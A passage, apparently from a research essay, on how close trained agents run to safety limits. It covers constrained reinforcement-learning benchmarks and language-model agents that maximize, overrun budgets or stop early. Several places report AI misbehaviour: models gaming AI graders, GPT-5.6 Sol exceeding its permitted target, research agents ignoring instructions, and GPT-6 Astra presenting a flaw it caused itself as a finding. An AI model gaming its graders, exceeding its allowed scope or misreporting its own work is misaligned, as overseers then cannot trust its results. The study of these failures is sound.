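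The experiment counts against assuming that every trained agent reaches the boundary, even when the theorem applies, but it doesn't show that CRPO is always cautious. In *CRAX*, CRPO finished Point Goal at a cost of 24.8, although that version of the task has more goals and denser hazards, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the distance from the limit clearly depends on more than which safety method is used. Tomilin and colleagues also combined the Lagrangian penalty with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and on Point Goal the PPO agent finished at a cost of 24.9 and the SAC agent at 5.4.

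### Costs reached in benchmarks

The table shows the average final cost over ten training runs on the easiest level of each *CRAX* task, with a budget of 25 throughout. P3O increases a penalty each time the agent exceeds the budget, and FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy.

| Task | No limit | Lagrangian | Lagrangian with PID | P3O | FOCOPS | CRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
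| Point Goal | 100.4 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 24.8 |
| Reacher Reach | 84.8 | 23.9 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 21.3 |
| Point Push | 227.7 | 17.6 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 24.4 | 25.0 |
| Point Circle | 45.0 | 25.3 | 21.8 | 29.0 | 32.5 | 24.7 |
| Spider Lift | 59.5 | 9.6 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 1,153.0 | 12.0 | 14.3 | 19.3 | 3.1 | 29.0 |
| Walker Pathway | 15.0 | 16.6 | 12.6 | 16.2 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
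| Humanoid Height | 20.2 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 4.9 |

In the first six tasks, the agent without a limit goes over 25. Of the 30 results from the five constrained methods on those tasks, 14 are within 2 units of the limit, 13 are further below it and 3 are further above. All 14 close results come from the first four tasks, in which a ball or an arm moves among hazards or boundaries. In Spider Lift and Humanoid Velocity, nine of the ten results are well inside the limit.

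Some of those nine agents hardly learned the task. FOCOPS earned 0.4 on Spider Lift, compared with 16.8 for the agent without a limit, so its low cost comes from barely walking. P3O earned 16.6 on the same task, almost as much as the agent without a limit, at a cost of 12.1, which suggests that the limit hardly restricted it. However, the agent without a limit isn't a reliable guide to the best possible reward. On the second level of Point Goal, it earned only 30.0, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 within the limit.

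The results also vary between runs. For ten runs, the 95 percent confidence interval is about ±5 percent of the average on Point Goal and Point Circle, and about ±30 percent on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. These figures combine reward and cost and average over the methods. The Lagrangian agent's 17.6 on Point Push is well below the limit, but its average was 25.2 over three runs in a separate test with the same settings.

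Rao and colleagues set the safety limit at zero and tested robots under a speed limit while a second program disturbed them. This table gives the average cost across five runs and the standard deviation, since an average can hide one very bad run. JointSAC is Rao and colleagues' own method.

| Robot | Limit | PPO with Lagrangian | SAC with Lagrangian | JointSAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 0 | 0.89 ± 0.38 | 0.12 ± 0.12 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
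| Half-cheetah | 0 | 152.87 ± 341.14 | 0.15 ± 0.34 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0 | 1.38 ± 1.95 | 17.06 ± 32.27 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Walker | 0 | 1.56 ± 1.48 | 0.76 ± 0.61 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |

The half-cheetah's average cost of 152.87 almost certainly comes from one run with a cost of about 760 and four with costs near zero, since those five numbers would give the reported average and standard deviation. Someone who trained that robot once would therefore have about a one in five chance of getting a very unsafe agent.

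Researchers disagree about what a good cost is. Fan and colleagues prefer an agent that is close to the limit, while *SGPC* counts a lower cost as better. Tomilin and colleagues count how often each method earns the most reward among those with a cost under the limit of 25. On the easiest level of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned the most reward but lost to the Lagrangian agent because its cost was 25.1 instead of 24.9. This rule gives researchers a reason to tune their methods to land just below the limit, so the scoring can remove safety margins.

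### How quickly agents reach the limit

Training curves give some idea of how quickly agents learn. Tomilin and colleagues trained a Lagrangian agent to run a four-legged robot under a speed limit, both in their own simulator and in an older one. The agent's reward leveled off after about 1 million steps in the new simulator and 1.9 million in the older one, while the cost oscillated around 25 in both. One million steps is about 14 hours of simulated time, but simulators run much faster than real time. For a two-jointed arm, a training run of 500 million steps simulates 116 days and takes 13 minutes on one graphics processor.

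In calendar time, this is much faster than any drift accident researchers have described. But the agent takes a million or more actions on the way, so it may not be fast per decision.

Many agents also start above the limit and come down to it, because they have to find out which behavior counts against it before they can avoid that behavior. Tomilin and colleagues looked at four methods in detail on Humanoid Velocity. All four ended within the limit, but three exceeded it during training, and P3O's excess, averaged over all of training, was larger than the limit itself. This hurts nobody in a simulator, but an agent that learned on a real machine would do its damage early, and a table of final results wouldn't show it.

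### What an average cost hides

A CMDP limits the average cost, so individual episodes can exceed the limit. In the Point Goal mixture above, about 84 percent of episodes cost 10.2 and 16 percent cost 100.4, four times the limit, for an average of 25. An agent would also average 25 if every episode cost exactly 25, which would never exceed the limit, or if 96 percent of episodes cost 26 and the rest cost 1, which would exceed it nearly all the time.

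The three agents look the same in a benchmark table but would differ in practice. If harm begins at a cost of 60 in one episode, only the mixture does harm, in about one episode in six. If harm begins at 25.5, the second agent is by far the worst.

A designer could instead use a chance constraint, such as allowing at most 1 percent of episodes to exceed a cost of 25. If costs are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 10, the average can then be at most about 25 − 2.326 × 10 = 1.7. With the same spread, an agent that averages 24.9 would exceed 25 in about half of its episodes. *CRAX* reports final costs as averages over 128 test episodes, so they don't show how often an agent exceeds the limit.

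### Sudden changes as agents improve

If weak training leaves an agent inside its limit, better training might change its behavior, perhaps abruptly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) reported early evidence of abrupt changes in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They gave agents of varying ability flawed objectives in four simulated settings. In one, the agent drove a car joining a highway, and its objective was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small neural networks merged normally, but those with larger ones stopped on the ramp, because merging slows down the more numerous cars already on the highway. Stopping raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time, which was what the designers cared about.

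Pan and colleagues called such shifts phase transitions. They are worrying because tests on the smaller agents would not have revealed the problem. However, the agent had no stated limit to approach. Its objective left out the stopped car's delay, much as the workshop's objective left out ventilation checks.

Later work suggests that the change is not always sudden. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained language models to score well with an imperfect stand-in for a judge. As training went on, the scores from the judge itself rose and then fell along a smooth curve, and larger models did not exploit the stand-in more than smaller ones.

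Where a limit is stated and measured, better agents may earn more reward from the same safety budget. Tomilin and colleagues varied the training settings of their Lagrangian agent. On Point Push, restricting how much each update could change the policy raised the agent's reward from 25.3 to 81.2, while its safety cost went from 24.6 to 24.9. On the task with the jointed arm, encouraging more random exploration raised the reward from 38.0 to 117.3 and lowered the cost from 25.6 to 24.3.

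Those agents were already at the limit. By contrast, on the hardest level of Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot steps between hazard zones, ordinary training produced agents that left much of the budget unused. Agents that first trained without a limit used more of it and earned more reward. This supports the view that some margins last only until training improves. None of these tests varied the size of the neural network, so they can't rule out the kind of jump that Pan and colleagues found.

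### Keeping agents away from the limit

The simplest protection is to state a budget below the real limit, as an engineer does with a back-off, but each further unit of margin reduces reward by more than the last. Tomilin and colleagues trained Lagrangian agents with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, and the agents adapted to each. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward by much more than raising it to 35 increased it. The agent with the reward of 2c − c²/100 shows a mild version of this, losing 16 from the lower budget and gaining 14 from the higher one.

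Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reward the agent for staying inside the limit. If x is the estimated cost minus the budget, their penalty is:

- ηx when the agent is over budget
- ηα(exp(x/α) − 1) when it is under, which is negative and so acts as a bonus

The bonus grows quickly just inside the limit and then levels off, so the agent gains little by moving further from it. With their η of 20, the agent in the example would stop about 2.6α units short of the budget, which is 1.3 units if α is 0.5 and 0.26 units if α is 0.1.

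Their experiments show the same tradeoff. With a budget of 25, simulated running robots stayed within the limit best when α was 0.5. When α was 0.1, they earned more reward but often broke the limit. Hazra and colleagues also state a theorem that a large enough η leaves the best policy unchanged. That can't be right for a binding limit when η is greater than the shadow price, because the agent would gain by stepping back from the limit.

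Chen and colleagues add a multiple of the logarithm of the margin to the objective. The logarithm falls without bound as the margin approaches zero, which pushes the agent back harder the closer it gets to the limit. In the example, a multiple of 3 gives a margin of about 2 units and a multiple of 0.3 gives about 0.2. They also deliberately underestimate the margin to allow for noisy feedback, and limit each update to at most half of the remaining margin.

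They tested it on a small language model, using simulated judges to score how helpful and how harmless its answers were. With no limit, training made the model violate the harmlessness requirement by a wide margin. With a Lagrangian-type method, 43.5 percent of the policies during training violated the requirement, and the helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.94. With the logarithm, no policy violated it and the score reached 2.74, so keeping the safety margin reduced the improvement by about a third. The test was very small, with eight trainable numbers and three runs.

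The guarantee also weakens as the required score gets closer to the best possible one, because the theory then requires a smaller multiple of the logarithm, and the guaranteed margin shrinks in proportion. Halving the acceptable shortfall from the best score also multiplies the theoretical number of human judgments by up to about 256.

Rao and colleagues' JointSAC, which had almost no violations in the table above, estimates the future reward and the smallest future safety margin for each action, assuming an opponent interferes. It values the action at roughly the lower of the two estimates, so additional reward stops counting once it exceeds the safety estimate. JointSAC earned about a fifth less reward than the Lagrangian agents on the half-cheetah, but more than either of them on the walker. It needs a continuous measure of how far the robot is from failure. Rao and colleagues say such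 a measure is often hard to specify in the real world, and the Anacortes refinery did not have one for its steel.

Agents that learn from recordings can pick up a safety margin from them. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) illustrate why this is useful in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated car that earns more reward the faster it goes but has a speed limit of 10. An agent trained only on recordings of cars driving at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit. When it also learned from recordings of slower cars, it drove smoothly and stayed under the limit.

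Their method discards the recordings that went over budget and relabels the rest as if each had used the full budget. With a budget of 25, it adds 15 to the remaining cost at every step of a recording that had a total cost of 10. An agent later told to stay within 25 then imitates all the safe recordings, not just the few that came close to the limit. The method met the limits in 35 of 38 tasks. On 21 of those tasks, its average cost was 73 percent of the limit, compared with 106 percent for an earlier method that learned from the recordings' original costs. Its reward score was also lower, at 0.42 compared with 0.54. The size of the margin depends on the recordings, so an agent trained on recordings of people who had already drifted to the limit would have little margin to copy.

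## Language-model agents: Whether they maximize or stop at enough

The agents in the last section trained on a numerical reward and a stated budget, and many ended up close to that budget. Language models, by contrast, first learn to predict human text, including a great deal of human caution, and only then train on rewards for good answers or finished tasks. Companies now run them as agents that use tools for hours or days at a time. Such an agent could behave like the program that holds the vessel at its maximum, or like the operator who stops once the shift meets its quota.

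### What reward does to a network

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes a trained network but does not become its goal. Turner disagreed with the many people who expected training to produce "reward optimizers", which Turner defines as agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. For example, an agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimizer if it reliably chose the reward signal over the pizza.

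The argument rests on how the training works. After each attempt, a basic policy-gradient method changes the network's adjustable numbers θ by

η × R × ∇ log π(a | s),

where R is the reward, η is a step size, and the last term is the direction that makes action a more likely in situation s. Reward only sets how strongly the method reinforces what the network just did, so the network never has to represent reward at all.

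Suppose a network is rewarded for throughput and chooses between running the vessel at 94 °C, which yields 85 units, and at 99 °C, which yields 97.5. It initially chooses the hotter setting 10 percent of the time. With η at 0.01, the average update raises that share to 90 percent after about 210 attempts. The network now runs the vessel close to the 100 °C limit out of habit. If someone raised the limit to 105 °C, an optimizer would recalculate and raise the temperature toward the new limit, while this network would stay at 99 °C until it was trained further. A language model can read the new limit in its instructions, so its response would depend on how its trained behavior generalizes.

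Whether a system is following a habit or pursuing a goal matters less for safety margins than it first appears, because either can bring the system close to a limit. The two kinds of system behave differently when the limit moves or when there is a way to gain that training never covered.

Some critics questioned the essay's scope, and Turner later added a note restricting it to methods like the one above. A system that plans by searching for actions with high predicted reward does optimize reward in the ordinary sense. Other critics pointed out that the training algorithm pushes reward up regardless of the network's goals, so extended training may select networks that act as if they were maximizing reward. *Two notions of a goal* separates the states an agent tries to reach from the metric that scores its success. It adds that after deployment, an agent with a training cut-off optimizes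 only its actions, whereas a continual learner also keeps revising its goals. A vessel network that retrained every week would therefore follow a moving limit with a delay.

Some critics argue that language models do pursue reward, because they sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something different. This is a commentator's judgment, not a controlled test. The behavior also fits Turner's account, since training with AI graders could instill the habit of pleasing them.

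### Tests where more is not better

A more direct approach is to give a model a task in which maximizing is a mistake. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, four such tasks. Each run lasted 100 steps, and each model had 10 runs per task. At every step the model saw the full history and its scores, then answered with one or two whole numbers. The tasks were:

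- keep one quantity near a target while it fluctuates at random
- do the same for two independent quantities at once
- divide up to 10 units per step between two totals, where each further unit is worth less and an uneven split incurs a penalty
- harvest a resource that regrows faster when more of it remains

Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity. With two quantities or two totals, they often behaved sensibly for a while and then pushed one number up without stopping. These are some of the published examples:

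| Task | Model | Step when the pattern began | After 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two quantities near a target of 100 | GPT-4o mini | 8, accelerating from 31 | 10,978 above target |
| Same | GPT-4o mini | 42 | 227 above target |
| Same | GPT-4o mini | 67 | 131 above target |
| Two totals | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 1,076 and 154 |
| Two totals, with a hint to balance them | GPT-4o mini | 6 | 125 and 1,105 |

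The steps are approximate because Pihlakas and Kuriakose picked them out by reading the logs. In the third run, the quantity was already 48 units too high at step 62.

It is unclear how often this happens. Some runs went well throughout, and the paper gives examples instead of failure rates. Its abstract says the failures "emerge reliably", while *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, a plan for follow-up work, says models flip into this mode "occasionally". The raw logs are public, so someone could work out the failure rate from them.

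These models were not maximizing their scores. At step 99 of the worst run, the model earned 325 points for consumption and lost 109,840 for being so far above the target. Claude 3.5 Haiku's last harvest in the table earned about 0.9 points, against a penalty of 460 for imbalance. A model maximizing its total score would have kept both quantities in range, because leaving the range by even one unit loses 110 points. The models' behavior resembled runaway maximizing but was worse for the objective than doing almost nothing. This is a different danger from settling on a limit, since these models went past it.

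Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations but test none of them. The models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions. Or their training may have added several rewards together in fixed proportions, which favors corner solutions, as in the workshop's linear program. In that case, training on rewards with diminishing returns should teach the models to balance their objectives.

In the harvesting task, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and slowed the regrowth, while GPT-4o mini took too little. GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its ceiling of 20 units and, in one run, settled into taking 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation. Under the task's rules, a full stock can supply 5 units at every step indefinitely, so the model's average of 3 left two-fifths of the safe harvest untouched. It apparently left this informal margin because it was repeating a pattern.

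Nobody seems to have repeated these tests on 2026 models, and both of the tested models are now old as well as small. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) warns that a model with some training in environmental ethics may still choose to destroy poorly understood living systems when it has a quota to meet or is told to treat one metric as its only objective. There is also evidence that behavior near limits can change quickly between model generations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models given a difficult or impossible task go beyond the target they are allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test measures only how often models exceed the limit, so it doesn't show how much margin the newer model leaves.

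### Agents that stop early

Much of the recent evidence suggests that language-model agents stop too soon. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own model use and separate credits for experiments. It could check what remained at any time, and its instructions encouraged it to use the money. One agent used just over a third of the $3,000 and the other about 40 percent. One planned to explore for about 42 hours but committed to a method after five. The original authors rejected both resulting papers.

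This only partly fits Simon's sense of satisficing, because the agents stopped even though their own reviewers never accepted the work. One agent declared the project complete seven hours before its deadline, shortly after its reviewer rejected the work again. Without an acceptable offer, Simon's house seller would have kept looking or lowered the price. The agents did something like lowering the price when they narrowed their claims and added caveats until they could call the paper honest. The study also gave them no way to abstain, so submitting a weak paper may have been the only way to finish.

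Web-search agents show the same habit on a larger sample. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, varied how many searches an agent could make while answering hard questions. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Searches allowed | Searches used on average | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% |
| 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% |
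| 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% |

The agent was allowed 100 searches but left 86 percent of them unused, and it was wrong seven times out of eight. Liu and colleagues found that it stopped because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. Its aspiration level was far too low for the questions.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard for employees. In an earlier round of the same project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra settled for a flawed result. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, the units of text that models read and write, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported this as a finding about the models' abilities, although it had set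 the limit itself.

### Agents that run out

Other agents exhaust their budgets. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that this agent spent its full $3,000 in just over two days and then had about 100 hours left that it could not use. In linear programming terms, the budget was a binding constraint and the time limit was slack. A better plan would have spent the money more slowly.

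*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to turn their own ability at a task into something cheap that could do the task without them. In 21 of 60 runs, the agent hit the budget limit before submitting its work. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, often declared the task complete early in the run. Letting agents exceed the budget improved some of them substantially, but most results still fell short of what the underlying model could do directly.

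The most likely explanation for both patterns is that agents are bad at estimating the resources a task will take. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) let five models work without a budget limit in four environments and logged the resources each run used. They then replayed the runs and asked the same model, turn by turn, how much more it would need. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the model underestimated the remaining amount more often than it overestimated it. On tasks that were going to fail, models still mostly predicted success after using 60 percent of the budget. Stopping at the first prediction of failure would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens on failed attempts, while reducing the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

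An agent that underestimates costs will tend to overrun a tight budget and stop well inside a generous one. It can do both without maximizing anything. The leftover budget is like the margin that operators leave because they can't watch 64 readings at once, and it should shrink as models get better at estimating.

### Unused effort is a different margin

All of these studies measure effort budgets, and unused effort does not protect anyone from a hazard. An agent that stops at its first acceptable plan may still use the whole solvent allowance, as the workshop manager did after accepting the planning software's first suggestion. Stopping early can also mean skipping checks. The research agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and ignored instructions about how long to explore, which looks more like Rasmussen's effort gradient than caution.

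The software around the model may determine when an agent stops. A reader of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the Kirgis team's own summary, objected that budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough look like properties of that software. The GPT-5.6 Sol run used different software and reproduced nearly all the failures, but it overspent where the others had underspent. This suggests that budget use in particular could depend on the setup.

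### The comparison nobody has published

The evidence so far compares models' behavior with a budget or with what a good researcher would do. Nobody seems to have given people and language models the same task with a stated limit and measured the margin each group keeps. The nearest study is the *AI R&D Evaluation Report* from METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR gave 61 human experts and two models, now long out of date, the same seven research tasks under equal time limits. The models did better with two hours, and the people gained more from extra time. These results show who benefits from continuing, but they don't measure how close either group goes to a limit.

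The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Experienced operators, novices and several language models could each run a simulation of the heated vessel, with a written maximum of 100 °C. In half the sessions, damage would begin at 97 °C without participants being told, though there would be a faint sign such as a change in vibration. Some participants would be given a quota of 85 units, and others would be told to make as much as possible. Some would start with a cool vessel and others with one already at the limit, since a satisficer's margin depends on the starting temperature.

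The simulator would log the signed gap to 100 °C every minute to measure speed and sharpness. The experimenters would measure tolerance by adding a growing error to the thermometer until damage began. If the average gap varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 3 °C, about 36 sessions per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 2 °C between groups. Thirty-six sessions with one model would show only how that model behaves, so the study would need several models.

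People in a simulator know that nothing can explode, just as the Swedish drivers knew they were facing a balloon, and a model may also recognize that it is being tested. This awareness would distort the absolute margins more than the comparison between instructions.

### How training could move an agent toward the limit

Even if an agent stops at enough today, developers have several ways to change that. They regard unused budget as a defect, as Fan and colleagues did with their navigation agents.

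Reinforcement learning can do so by rewarding results, as in the two-setting vessel example. Without a limit, it pushed Chen and colleagues' small language model far past the harmlessness requirement. But training can also reward stopping. Lin and colleagues first trained a small model on examples, which raised its accuracy at judging whether a task was feasible from 25.5 percent to about 90 percent. Reinforcement learning then improved the model's cost estimates on a puzzle game, but it failed completely without the earlier training on examples. Whether a model learns to maximize or stop depends on what the developer rewards, and most developers reward finished work.

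### Longer search

Agents can be made to search longer without additional training. Whenever their agent proposed an answer, Liu and colleagues had the software tell the agent that it still had budget and should look at more sources. Accuracy rose and then leveled off, but showing the agent a running count of its remaining budget raised accuracy further. Kirgis and colleagues quote a note from the organizers of another benchmark, PostTrainBench, saying that they manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

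*Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) moves the decision about when to stop from the model to a search procedure. The procedure generally doesn't stop at the first valid answer, but explores alternatives until it reaches the hard budget limit. It does keep a reserve for cases where it has found no answer. If the remaining tokens then fall below a set share, it stops exploring and forces an answer from its most promising branch. Control engineers would call this reserve a back-off, and here it protects the token budget. A designer could build in a similar reserve for a temperature or a dose, but would have to know that one was needed.

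More search helps only if it finds better options. Kirgis and colleagues doubted that extra weeks would have helped their agents, which kept refining weak ideas and never started over.

### Many parallel attempts

Running many copies addresses that weakness, and it can make a group of satisficers act almost like an optimizer. Suppose several agents each act like the workshop manager with an aspiration of 20, drawing plans at random and submitting the first that earns at least that much. The company uses only one of the submitted plans. As before, the safety rule allows 15 units of exposure, but harm begins at 14.

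| Agents | Plan the company keeps | Average earnings | Average unused allowance | Plans that do harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The only one | 21.8 | 1.89 | 26% |
| 10 | Highest earnings | 23.8 | 0.62 | 79% |
| 100 | Highest earnings | 24.6 | 0.20 | 99.9% |
| 10 | Largest unused allowance | 20.6 | 3.77 | Almost none |

No agent in the table maximizes, and none has changed its aspiration. The company's rule for choosing among them does all the work.

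Real agents also gain from this kind of selection. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that separate runs of one agent on the same task often got stuck at very different scores, even with considerable extra computing. The remedy is to copy the agent periodically, give each copy the accumulated files but a fresh conversation, and continue from the copy that scores highest. Across 13 long research and engineering tasks, this beat a single run by 66 percent and the best of several independent runs by 44 percent, for the same total computing. These figures imply that the best of several independent runs beat a single run by about 15 percent.

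The scores in that study measure only task performance, so they don't show whether the winning attempts also ran closer to any safety limit. In the workshop, the winning attempts do run closer to the limit, because earnings and exposure rise together near the best corner. The last row of the table shows that the same ten agents can double the margin if the company selects for it, though the company then earns about 1.2 less than with a single agent.
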